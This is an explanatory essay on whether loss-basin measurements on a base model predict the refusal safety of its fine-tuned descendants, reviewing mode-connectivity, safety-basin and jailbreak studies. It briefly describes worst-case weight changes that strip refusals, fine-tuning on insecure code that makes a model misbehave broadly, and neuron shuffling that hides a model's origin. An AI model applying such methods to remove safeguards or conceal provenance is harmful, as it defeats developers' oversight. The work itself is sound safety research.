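# Can a base model's loss basin predict the safety of its fine-tuned descendants?

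## What the question means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. This is usually called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch.

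Suppose a developer is about to publish a model in this way. It tests the model on a few thousand harmful requests, finds that the model refuses nearly all of them, and writes up the result. Within months, strangers have fine-tuned the model into thousands of others, including a maths tutor, a Japanese translator, a role-playing partner, and a version trained to refuse nothing. Nobody will test most of these. What can anyone infer about them from the developer's results on the original model?

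The numbers in this example are realistic. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives there, spread over five generations. By the summer of 2026, Alibaba's whole line of Qwen models had 151,448, and people were adding about 200 a day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. These counts include more than fine-tuned models. Thirteen of the IBM model's eighteen direct offspring were quantizations, which are copies with weights rounded to save memory. Here, a *descendant* is a model made by training a given starting model further. There are fewer descendants than derivatives, but still far too many to test one by one.

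Safety tests on a base model might carry over to its fine-tuned descendants, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them only a little. If the descendants all end up in the same region of possible weights, knowing that region may be enough to predict their safety.

### Weights, losses and basins

The weights of a model with seven billion weights are the coordinates of one point in a space of seven billion dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Training moves the point in a direction that depends on a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on some set of examples. For language, the usual loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability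 was one in a hundred.

We can picture weight space as a landscape whose height at each point is the loss. A *loss basin* is a connected region of weight space where a specified loss stays low. The loss must be specified because measuring it on different examples gives a different landscape.

Published models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict a huge amount of text, which produces the *pretrained base*. Alignment training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, mostly from example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. This produces the *aligned checkpoint* (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights).

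Other people then fine-tune the model, commonly by one of two methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the network's weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The corrected model is still an ordinary point in weight space. LoRA limits the directions in which each matrix can move, but not how far it can move.

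Either way, subtraction gives the change that fine-tuning made. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining models through their weights, uses the standard name for this difference, the *task vector*:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Here θ stands for the full list of weights. The length of τ is the distance that the model has moved.

To find out whether two models A and B share a basin, researchers usually walk in a straight line from one to the other and measure the loss on the way. The models along the line are

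θ(α) = (1−α)θA + αθB, with α running from 0 to 1,

and the *loss barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its two ends:

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θA) + L(θB)]

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure for image classifiers, using the error rate instead of the loss. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is close to zero. Because some tolerance is unavoidable in practice, Frankle and colleagues accepted a rise in error of less than 2%, measured at 30 points along each line.

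### An example with two weights

Take a "model" with only two weights, x and y. Let its language loss be 2 + y², and let its refusal loss, which measures how badly it does at turning down harmful requests, be (x² − 1)². The pretrained base sits at (0, 0), with a language loss of 2 and a refusal loss of 1. Two teams now teach it to refuse. Team A's training carries it to (−1, 0) and team B's to (1, 0), so the task vectors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both teams have succeeded completely: refusal loss is zero at either point. This is what lies between them:

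| α | Weights | Language loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model A) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (−0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.56 |
| 1 (model B) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The two models share a basin for language, where the barrier is 2 − 2 = 0, but not for refusal, where it is 1 − 0 = 1. Both models refuse, but their average is the untrained base, which does not refuse.

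Suppose a stranger then fine-tunes model B on cooking recipes, and it ends at (0.2, 0.1). Language loss rises from 2 to 2.01, which nobody would notice, but refusal loss rises from 0 to 0.92, nearly back to the base model's level. The example shows that a low barrier in one loss doesn't constrain the other. It doesn't prove anything about actual models, whose losses depend on billions of weights and have no such simple formulas.

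### Complications in measuring barriers

The formula above suits two models with about the same loss. If A has a loss of 2 and B a loss of 4, and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other, the formula gives a barrier of 4 − 3 = 1, although there is no hump between them. Several later papers therefore subtract the weighted average (1−α)L(θA) + αL(θB) at each point, which makes the barrier zero in this case. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) both do this. The choice matters when comparing a starting model with its descendant, since fine-tuning tends to change the loss on almost any text.

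The test for a shared basin uses a straight line because allowing curves would make the term useless. Earlier work had found that a curved path of low loss joins practically any two well-trained networks of the same design, so nearly all of them would share one basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) criticized the loose use of "basin" and proposed a stricter definition. They defined it as a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) where the loss stays close to its average, with clearly higher loss just outside. Few experiments check all of these conditions, and most measure the loss along only one line or a handful.

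A barrier between two models is weak evidence that they behave differently, because one can also appear between models that behave identically. For example, a tiny network might compute φ(ax) + φ(bx), where φ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With (a, b) = (1, −1), it returns the absolute value of x. With (−1, 1), it does the same, since the two neurons have swapped places. But the midpoint, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. Large networks allow an enormous number of such swaps, and two separate pretraining runs are unlikely to put their neurons in the same order. Models fine-tuned from one base generally inherit its order, which is a large part of why people expect them to stay connected.

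### Two different things called "base"

Studies in this area use "base model" for two different starting points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the final checkpoint of one pretraining run, before any safety training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it means a model that already meets its developer's alignment goals, and the paper's theory concerns how the model stops meeting them.

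The "base_model" field on a Hugging Face model page names whatever parent the model's maker fine-tuned, so a "base model" in this sense may already be instruction-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the twenty "pre-trained" models with the most offspring in a sample of 455 mostly small models. At least seven of the twenty are instruct or chat models. The one with the most offspring, 28, is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an aligned checkpoint.

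The developer's question depends on whether fine-tuning starts from a pretrained base or an aligned checkpoint, so a result about one does not answer the question for the other. A pretrained base has no refusal training to lose. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after alignment training and found working guardrails only in the aligned version. A pretrained base can therefore affect the safety of its descendants only through how well later safety training takes hold, or through what the model knows and can do once it complies. An aligned checkpoint has already learned to refuse, so the question is how much of that behavior survives fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues note that even harmless training material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken it.

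People also confuse two kinds of region. An aligned checkpoint lies in a basin of language loss. It also lies in what Peng and colleagues named a *safety basin*, the surrounding region in which random changes to the weights leave its refusals intact and its safety score almost unchanged. The two regions need not have the same shape or size. Average loss over ordinary text is also a poor way to detect lost refusals. If one example in ten thousand is a harmful request, and fine-tuning raises the loss on the proper refusal by 5, an enormous change, the average rises by only 0.0005.

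### What counts as safety, and how researchers score it

Most of the evidence concerns refusals. The common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Simple methods of detecting refusals can make mistakes. Peng and colleagues, for example, searched the answers to 80 harmful requests for stock refusal phrases. When they gave the pretrained Llama 2 the chat model's prompt format, it sometimes repeated the safety instructions at the top of the prompt. The search counted this as a refusal, so the model scored better than it should have, even though it had no guardrails.

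Chang and colleagues used a second language model, trained to recognise refusals, as the judge. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt, because the same model may refuse once and comply the next time, and they discarded garbled answers, which are neither refusals nor help. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers by hand. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even careful people often disagree about what counts as a refusal.

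An overall attack success rate doesn't show *which* requests get through. If one model fails on the first two of four test prompts and another fails on the last two, both have a rate of 50% but they share no weakness. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these lists between models. In this example, the correlation would be −1. The list is more useful than the rate to a developer who has found a model's jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals) and wants to warn the people who run its descendants.

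Safety covers more than refusal. A model may turn down every request for a bomb recipe and still give dangerous medical advice or deceive the person using it. Scoring this kind of misbehaviour usually takes a human or machine grader who reads free-form answers. Springer and colleagues instead divide alignment into separate skills, including refusal and medical accuracy, and score each by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. They measure damage to a skill by how far this average falls after fine-tuning. The score is smooth, so it can be analysed with calculus, and it can register damage before any answer changes. But it requires a set of ideal answers, and it doesn't show what the model does instead of giving them. There is much more evidence on refusals than on any other behaviour, and a forecast of refusal rates covers only part of safety.

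### Four separate claims

If someone tells the developer that testing the base is enough, they may have any of four claims in mind.

The most modest reading of the question is that descendants stay in the starting model's basin. Loss barriers between models are direct evidence about this, once the loss is specified. The choice of descendants matters as much as the measurement, because "descendant" covers everything from an afternoon of LoRA to months of further pretraining. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) found no barrier in language loss between several pretrained bases and their instruct versions, but high barriers for models that had gone through long further training on code or mathematics.

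A further claim is that models in the same basin behave alike. Testing it requires comparing the behavior of pairs of models with a barrier near zero between them. A single pair with no barrier and very different refusals would disprove the strict form of the claim. A looser form is that models in the same basin behave more like each other than like models outside it. Testing that also requires comparison models with the same design and similar training that started from a different pretraining run.

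The forecasting claim is that some measurement on the base model predicts how safe its *typical* descendants will be. The natural test is to make the prediction first, then score descendants that weren't used to derive the prediction rule. The test needs many base models, because a thousand descendants of one base can show how much their safety varies but not whether safer bases have safer descendants. The forecast also has to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as predicting from the fine-tuning data alone. A successful forecast might not depend on the loss basin. A base model that learned a lot of dangerous chemistry in pretraining could pass that knowledge on to its descendants whatever the shape of its loss landscape.

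The strongest claim is that tests on the starting model limit how unsafe *any* descendant can be. Written out for descendants within a distance r of the start, it is

attack success rate of (θ(start) + τ) ≤ b, for every τ of length r or less.

Sampling can't establish this bound, because the bound covers every direction in weight space, including those that no test has tried. It requires a proof, and a single counterexample disproves it. The bound must hold even in the *worst-case direction*, the weight change of a given length that damages a behaviour most. In the two-weight example, a step of 0.5 from model B along y leaves the refusal loss at 0, while a step of the same length along x, away from model A, raises it to 1.56. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals will look for the second kind of step. A bound would limit the damage that person could do, provided r is at least as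 long as the steps that real fine-tuning takes and b is well below 100%, since no model can exceed 100% anyway.

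## Do fine-tuned models stay in the base model's basin?

Ordinary instruction tuning seems to leave a language model in its base model's basin when loss is measured as next-token loss on general text. Long further training on code or mathematics seems to move it out of that basin. Much of the evidence is indirect because it compares fine-tuned models with each other rather than with their base model.

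### Copies that share their early training

The idea grew out of an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, duplicated it, and trained both copies to the end on the same pictures in different random orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two finished networks' weights. When they duplicated the network before any training, the networks halfway along the line did no better than random guessing, even though both copies had started with identical weights. The only exception was a tiny network for reading handwritten digits.

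Copies of a network that split later in training had a lower barrier between them, and copies that split after a certain point had none. That point came 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% of the way through for ResNet-50, a larger one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Copies that split late also have less time to drift apart, which could by itself have explained the lower barriers. Frankle and colleagues tested this on two of the networks by giving the late-splitting copies a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same.

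A published model has finished pretraining, well past the 20% point, so we might expect copies fine-tuned from it to stay connected. But fine-tuning introduces new data, and Frankle and colleagues had kept the data the same. Neyshabur and colleagues tested the effect of new data by fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained network twice on each of several other datasets, including quick sketches and chest X-rays. Accuracy held up all along the line between the two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on that line did slightly better than either end. Pairs trained from scratch on the same datasets had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

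Distance alone doesn't explain why some pairs of networks have a barrier between them and others don't. Two X-ray networks trained from scratch ended 255 units apart in weight space and had a barrier between them, while two fine-tuned sketch networks ended nearly as far apart, at 219 units, and had none.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents this finding as "Theorem 1" and credits it to Neyshabur and colleagues. The theorem states that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, possibly on different tasks, remain in that checkpoint's basin. Neyshabur and colleagues' 2020 paper defines a basin and estimates from experiments how well particular pairs of networks satisfy the definition, but it contains no such theorem. Yang and colleagues then derive straight-line connectivity by assuming that the basin is roughly convex, which comes close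 to assuming the conclusion. The claim is also false as a general law, since Juneja and colleagues found classifiers fine-tuned from a single BERT checkpoint in separate basins.

Even when two models fine-tuned from the same base share a basin, the base may lie outside it. For example, two ImageNet networks fine-tuned on X-rays from the same base share a basin of low X-ray loss, but the base is outside it because it hasn't learned to read X-rays. To test whether a descendant has stayed in the base's basin, we need a loss that is already low for the base. For a language model, next-token loss on general text is the natural choice.

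### Language models and their instruct versions

Wang made this measurement in September 2026. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, is a stack of similar blocks. An embedding layer below the stack turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output head above it turns the resulting numbers into token probabilities. Wang mixed the weights of one block in a descendant with those of the same block in the base, in eleven steps from all descendant to all base, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Wang repeated this for every block, and in another test mixed all the blocks at once. At each step, Wang measured the loss on 24 passages of Wikipedia text, each 512 tokens long.

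The table gives the largest rise in loss above the descendant's own, in nats.

| Descendant | Training after the base | One block mixed | All blocks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction and safety | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | instruction and safety | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B | instruction and safety | 0.0016 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | instruction and safety | 0.0062 | 0.0000 |
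| Llama-3.2-1B | instruction and safety | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | long further training on mathematics | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | long further training on code | 9.09 | 6.73 |

A *nat* is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with the natural logarithm, as −ln p. If the loss rises by Δ nats, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of e^Δ. The instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B has a loss of 3.22 nats, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 25. Replacing its last block with the base model's adds 2.76 nats, which lowers that probability to about 1 in 400. Over a 20-token sentence the factors multiply, so the whole sentence becomes about 10²⁴ times less probable. A rise of 0.0062 nats makes the same sentence only 12% less probable.

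No reader would notice the smaller change in a model's writing. At a loss near 6, the text would be incoherent, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one. A model that guessed uniformly at random among 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary, would have a loss of 11.9. The worst of the Coder mixtures must have a loss close to that.

In the first four rows, the loss falls steadily along the path from the instruct model to the base's blocks, ending 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. Instruction training evidently made these models slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but it created no loss barrier between them and their bases.

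The last three rows are harder to interpret. Wang describes mixing the blocks, so the embedding layer and output head probably came from the descendant throughout. If so, the endpoint labelled "base" is a hybrid of the two models. The Llama-3.2-1B figures support this reading, because the loss is highest at that endpoint, at 5.91, and an intact Llama base would surely predict Wikipedia far better. The usual formula gives a barrier of only about 1.3, and even that comes from the loss rising towards the hybrid endpoint, with no peak in between.

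In these three cases, Wang found that parts of the two models no longer work together. This isn't quite the same as a barrier on the straight line between them. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. With (a, b) = (1, 4) or (2, 2), it multiplies by 4. A hybrid with a from the first version and b from the second multiplies by 2, which is badly wrong. The midpoint of the straight line, (1.5, 3), multiplies by 4.5, which is nearly right.

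The four flat results are more reliable because even the hybrid works in those cases. However, the path ends at that hybrid, which differs from the base model in its embedding layer and output head. The paper's discussion section still lists measuring the loss along such paths as future work, perhaps because that text is left over from an earlier draft. The exact figures should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

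Comparisons of weights support the view that fine-tuned models generally stay in the base model's basin. Wang computed the cosine similarity between matching blocks of base and descendant, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged above 0.99 for all eight instruct models and between 0.52 and 0.75 for the code and mathematics models. Wang then shuffled the neurons inside one block of a Qwen base without changing the block's output. The similarity between the shuffled neurons' weights and the instruct model's fell from 1.000 to 0.002. So instruction training had kept the neurons in the order that pretraining gave them, as we would expect if the model had stayed in the same basin.

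### What sends a descendant out of the basin

The amount of further training is the most likely reason that a fine-tuned model leaves its base model's basin. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the Qwen2.5 base and left its basin after long training on code. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) studied this and other causes using T5 and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards. Like Neyshabur and colleagues, they compared siblings, and they measured accuracy on the task the siblings had learned.

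Qin and colleagues' main task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs of models stayed connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps of full fine-tuning. But the distance between them kept growing, and Qin and colleagues suggest that with enough training two such models would leave the basin. Models also stayed connected when their learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, differed by a factor of five, though this doesn't rule out a loss of connection at much higher rates.

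Two models trained on separate halves of MNLI had no barrier between them. When the models were trained on different datasets for the same kind of task, accuracy on one dataset fell along the line between their weights as accuracy on the other rose, and no mixture did much worse than both ends. When the tasks were unrelated (MNLI and judging whether a film review is favourable), each model performed close to chance on the other's task. Qin and colleagues call such a pair disconnected. That is fair for the tasks' own losses, but the two models could still share a basin of general language loss, which the experiment didn't measure.

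The length of pretraining also matters, though probably not for any model a developer would publish now. Qin and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies from checkpoints along the way. For copies made after 6,250 steps, accuracy did not drop between the two sets of weights. They estimate that that much pretraining used about 5% of the computation that went into BERT, a language model from 2018.

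The effect of model size is less clear. Wang measured how far instruction training had moved each model, as a share of the length of its original weights. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the figure was 4.5% at half a billion weights, 1.1% at 3 billion and 1.5% at 7 billion. Llama-3.2-1B had moved 16% and Llama-3.1-8B 4.5%. Smaller models seem to move further, but their developers may have trained them differently, and Wang warns that the data are not enough to separate the effect of size from that of training.

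The instruct version of Google's first 2-billion-weight Gemma had moved 61%, compared with 36% for the 1.5-billion-weight Coder model, so you can't tell from a training stage's name how far it moves a model. Wang didn't measure the loss between that Gemma and its base, so we don't know whether it left the basin.

#### Reinforcement learning

Wang suggests that the Llama-3.2 models may have moved so far because their training relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. But the comparison is again between models that differ in other ways.

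Yang and colleagues mixed two versions of Qwen3-4B, an Instruct model that answers briefly and a Thinking model that reasons at length. They say developers train such thinking models with a combination of worked reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 78.4% for the Instruct model and 88.2% for the Thinking model. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% of the Thinking model scored 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%. None of these mixtures scored below the Instruct model, so the reinforcement learning didn't create a barrier between the two models in mathematical ability.

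The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and it measures mathematical accuracy rather than language loss. A cosine similarity above 0.99 doesn't prove connectivity, though Yang and colleagues cite it as proof. The two versions of Llama-3.2-1B are that similar, and Wang found that their parts are incompatible.

#### Small trainable modules and LoRA

Qin and colleagues tested fine-tuning with *adapters*, small new modules that a developer inserts into a frozen model and trains. The adapters had about 2.4% as many trainable weights as the full model. Two adapters that differed only in the order of their training data were almost perfectly connected, but accuracy dropped sharply between two that started from different random values.

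LoRA also trains a small number of new weights from a partly random start, which can cause the same trouble if researchers average those weights directly. In the simplest case, the two matrices that multiply to give a LoRA correction are single numbers. Suppose one descendant learns the correction 1 × 1 and another learns (−1) × (−1). Both add 1 to the original weight, so they are the same model. Averaging the two corrections gives 1, as it should, but averaging the factors first gives 0 × 0, which is no correction. A barrier between LoRA models is therefore evidence about the base's basin only if the researchers added each correction to the base's weights before they mixed the models.

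### Weight averaging as evidence

People who combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights are also testing the basin claim. The average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them, so if it performs as well as the two models do on average, there is no loss barrier at that point. The thesis *Model Merging* states the converse, that averaging models within a linearly connected region does not reduce performance.

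Averaging the weights of unrelated models can ruin their performance. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged two 6.9-billion-weight Pythia models from separate pretraining runs. Each model had a perplexity of about 13 on Wikipedia text (perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better), but their average had a perplexity of 558. Models fine-tuned from the same base can combine much better. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the best mixture of two such T5 models scored 87.9% on MNLI, compared with 87.5% for the better original.

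If averaging the weights of fine-tuned models produces a good model, it is more likely that they share a basin, but this can't replace measuring the loss along the line between them. The average is a single point, and the loss can be low there but higher on either side. An average of ten models tells us little about the line between any two of them. People also tend to publish the merges that worked, and they usually judge a merged model by its benchmark scores, which can hold steady while the loss on other text gets worse.

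### Connected models with different origins

Linear connectivity alone doesn't show that two models have a common ancestor. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two usual ways for models to become linearly connected. Either they share early training, or someone aligns the internal components of two separately trained models before interpolating between their weights.

The simplest way to do this is to match neurons. In the earlier two-neuron example, swapping the neurons of one copy gives it the same weights as the other, and the barrier disappears. Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2023 that reordering neurons could remove the barrier between separately trained networks, and *BUMP* (2026) builds on this result.

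For large language models, reordering isn't enough. Li and Shen worked with pairs of Pythia models, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. For the one-billion-weight pair, the barrier on Wikipedia text was 4.60 nats before matching and 4.75 after a standard matching of the weights. But a transformer's weights can also be changed in other ways without altering what it computes. For instance, one can rotate or stretch the numbers that pass between layers, provided the layers that read them undo the change. Li and Shen searched for the transformations of both models that gave the lowest loss along the line between them. This lowered the barrier for the one-billion-weight pair to 0.23. For the 6.9-billion-weight pair it fell from 3.74 to 0.18, and for two OLMo models with 7 billion weights from 8.10 to 1.53.

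The low figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Li and Shen tuned the transformations on the same kind of Wikipedia text they used for the test. On the 6.9-billion-weight line, perplexity drops from 13.2 to 9.7 near one end and then climbs to 15.7 in the middle. Loss therefore rises by 0.48 nats from the lowest point to the highest, well over twice the official barrier.

So a low barrier after matching doesn't show that two models have a common ancestor, though a low barrier without matching is much better evidence, given how high the unmatched Pythia and OLMo barriers were. A high barrier proves little either way, because Qwen2.5-Coder has a high barrier with the base it descends from, and anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its neurons without changing its output.

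If tests on a base model turn out to predict something about its descendants, the reason may be the training they share, and the basin may be only a by-product of that training.

### What a straight line leaves out

When the straight line between two models crosses a barrier, another path may still avoid it. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that pairs of small GPT-2 models still had a barrier between them after matching, but that the barrier was much lower along a path with one adjustable bend. Qin and colleagues likewise found smooth curves joining the adapters that no straight line could join.

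The loss can stay flat along the line between two models even if the low-loss region around that line narrows midway. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment of Frankle and colleagues on image classifiers and also measures curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises off the path. For copies that split moderately late, the loss along the line was already flat, but the curvature still varied strongly. Measuring how well a model tolerates random steps in any direction requires separate experiments.

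The answer also depends on which loss is measured. Li and Shen's matched billion-weight Pythia models had a barrier of just 0.23 nats, yet a mixture of them scored 64% on a set of science questions where the original model scored 84%. Wang found something similar between a base model and its own descendant. Replacing all 32 blocks of the Mistral instruct model with the base's blocks didn't raise the loss on Wikipedia, but it lowered the score on one science test from 59% to 52%. On a dozen prompts, the hybrid still wrote coherent and accurate text, but like the base, it continued the passage instead of answering it as an assistant would.

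Behaviour can also change abruptly along a line between two models where performance changes smoothly. Yang and colleagues counted how many answers contained the marker that opens explicit reasoning. The marker appeared in no answers when the Thinking model made up 30% of the mixture, in an average of 64% of answers when it made up half, and in virtually all answers when it made up 70%.

Language loss on a few thousand words of Wikipedia doesn't measure refusals, because the text contains no harmful requests to refuse. If that loss is flat along the line from an aligned model to its pretrained base, refusals must still fade somewhere along the line, but the loss doesn't show where.

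## Do models in the same basin behave the same way?

Models in the same basin don't necessarily behave the same way, since a model that answers harmful requests can probably share a basin of language loss with one that refuses them. The simplest example is a pretrained base model and its chat version. Peng and colleagues linearly interpolated between the weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat in 20 steps and tested each resulting model on the same 80 harmful requests. The attack success rate was high near the base model and close to zero near the chat model.

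They tested models along the line between the base and chat models twice, with and without the chat model's prompt template. With the template, the base model looks safer than it is because it repeats the template's safety instructions, which the search for refusal phrases counts as refusals. This problem doesn't arise without the template, and the chat model is still far safer than the base.

Another weakness of the search is that it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even gibberish. If the mixtures in the middle of the line could no longer write coherently, they would score as dangerous. So we need to know how language loss changes along the line.

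### Language loss between Llama 2 and its chat version

Peng and colleagues measured fluency only for random weight changes, not along this line. The closest evidence comes from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), which describes 36 mixtures of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama 2. The probabilities these mixtures assigned to a collection of texts changed continuously with the weights. That makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a barrier, because the loss could still rise and fall smoothly between the models.

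The two ends of this line also have different losses. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), the chat model's perplexity was more than four points above the base model's. Measuring the barrier fairly would therefore require the weighted-average version of the formula.

Other lines of this kind seem to have no high loss barrier. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that mixing a 3-billion-parameter model's weights from before and after alignment training gave a better compromise between alignment and retained abilities than a wide range of other methods. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found mixtures that were more accurate than the models at either end. Both results would be surprising if a high barrier separated the models. Wang found no barrier in language loss for four more recent pairs. Llama 2 probably has none either, but none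 of this work measured that line directly.

If so, the strict claim that models in one basin behave alike is false. A base model and its chat version may be an unfair pair, since alignment training is meant to change behaviour, but an aligned model can also lose its alignment without losing its abilities. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes, a kind of training known to make models misbehave well beyond coding. The model stayed in what the paper calls the "capability basin" but left the safety basin. A wide capability basin isn't quite the same as a zero loss barrier between two models, but this example is much closer to the developer's problem than the base and chat pair is.

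### BERT models that learned different rules

Juneja and colleagues instead studied models that don't share a basin. They used 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, the inference task that Qin and colleagues also used. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output layer that fine-tuning adds to BERT. Nearly all scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI questions.

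The models did not all use the same rule, however. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the words match will classify both as implied. McCoy and colleagues had built a test called HANS from sentence pairs like these. Juneja and colleagues mainly used the pairs where the words match but the second sentence isn't implied, so a model that relies on word overlap scores close to zero.

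They took the five best and the five worst models on these traps and measured ordinary MNLI loss along the straight lines between their weights. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but rose between a good model and a bad one. Image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint had shown no such split.

#### The convexity gap

To sort all 100 models into basins, Juneja and colleagues needed a distance between them. The usual barrier can miss a hill, because it compares each point only with the two ends of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier is zero, yet a hill 0.4 high separates the two dips. The *convexity gap* is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

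gap(A, B) = max over β and γ of barrier(θ(β), θ(γ)), with β and γ between 0 and 1.

In the example the gap is 0.4, which comes from the stretch between the dips.

They computed the gap for every pair of models, using 512 MNLI questions, and then applied spectral clustering, a method that groups items separated by small distances. One cluster contained 12 models, which averaged 10% on the HANS traps, and the best of them scored about 16%. The other cluster averaged 30%. On ordinary MNLI questions, the two clusters differed by only half a percentage point.

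Even the models in the better cluster got most of the trap examples wrong. But on another part of HANS, which tests for overreliance on grammatical structure, the models that did well tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use the structure of a sentence, sometimes naively, while those in the smaller one treat it as an unordered bag of words.

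A rival explanation was that the word-matching models sit at sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more. To test this, Juneja and colleagues searched a tiny box around each model for the weights with the highest loss, and calculated

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the model) / (1 + loss at the model).

A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS score much better than its sharpness did. This is not very surprising, because sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises around a single model, and two separate basins can be equally sharp.

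Juneja and colleagues tested whether the word-matching models just needed more training. They used a second task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and clustered the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Word-matching models near the border drifted towards the other cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. So a basin can trap a training run, and a partly trained model may already show which rule the finished one will follow.

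#### How far the BERT result reaches

The link between basins and behaviour was strongest on MNLI. On the Quora task, the clusters differed very little on the trap questions, scoring 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models shared a basin, but the one outside it was the best at judging unfamiliar kinds of sentence, so being outside the common basin isn't always bad.

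RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. The distance between two models' weights also predicted behaviour very well, so the barriers may not matter in themselves. The clusters largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer before the rest of the model. Fine-tuning a chat model normally keeps the existing output layer, so it doesn't involve the new layer that likely contributed to BERT's separate basins.

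### What fine-tuning can leave unchanged

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, proposed a general rule that fits the BERT result. They define two models as *mechanistically similar* if both can ignore the same changes to their input. A classifier that recognises planes by their shape does no worse when someone replaces the sky behind them, but one that relies on the sky does. In symbols, if I(θ) is the set of input changes that don't raise the model's loss, two models are similar when

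I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

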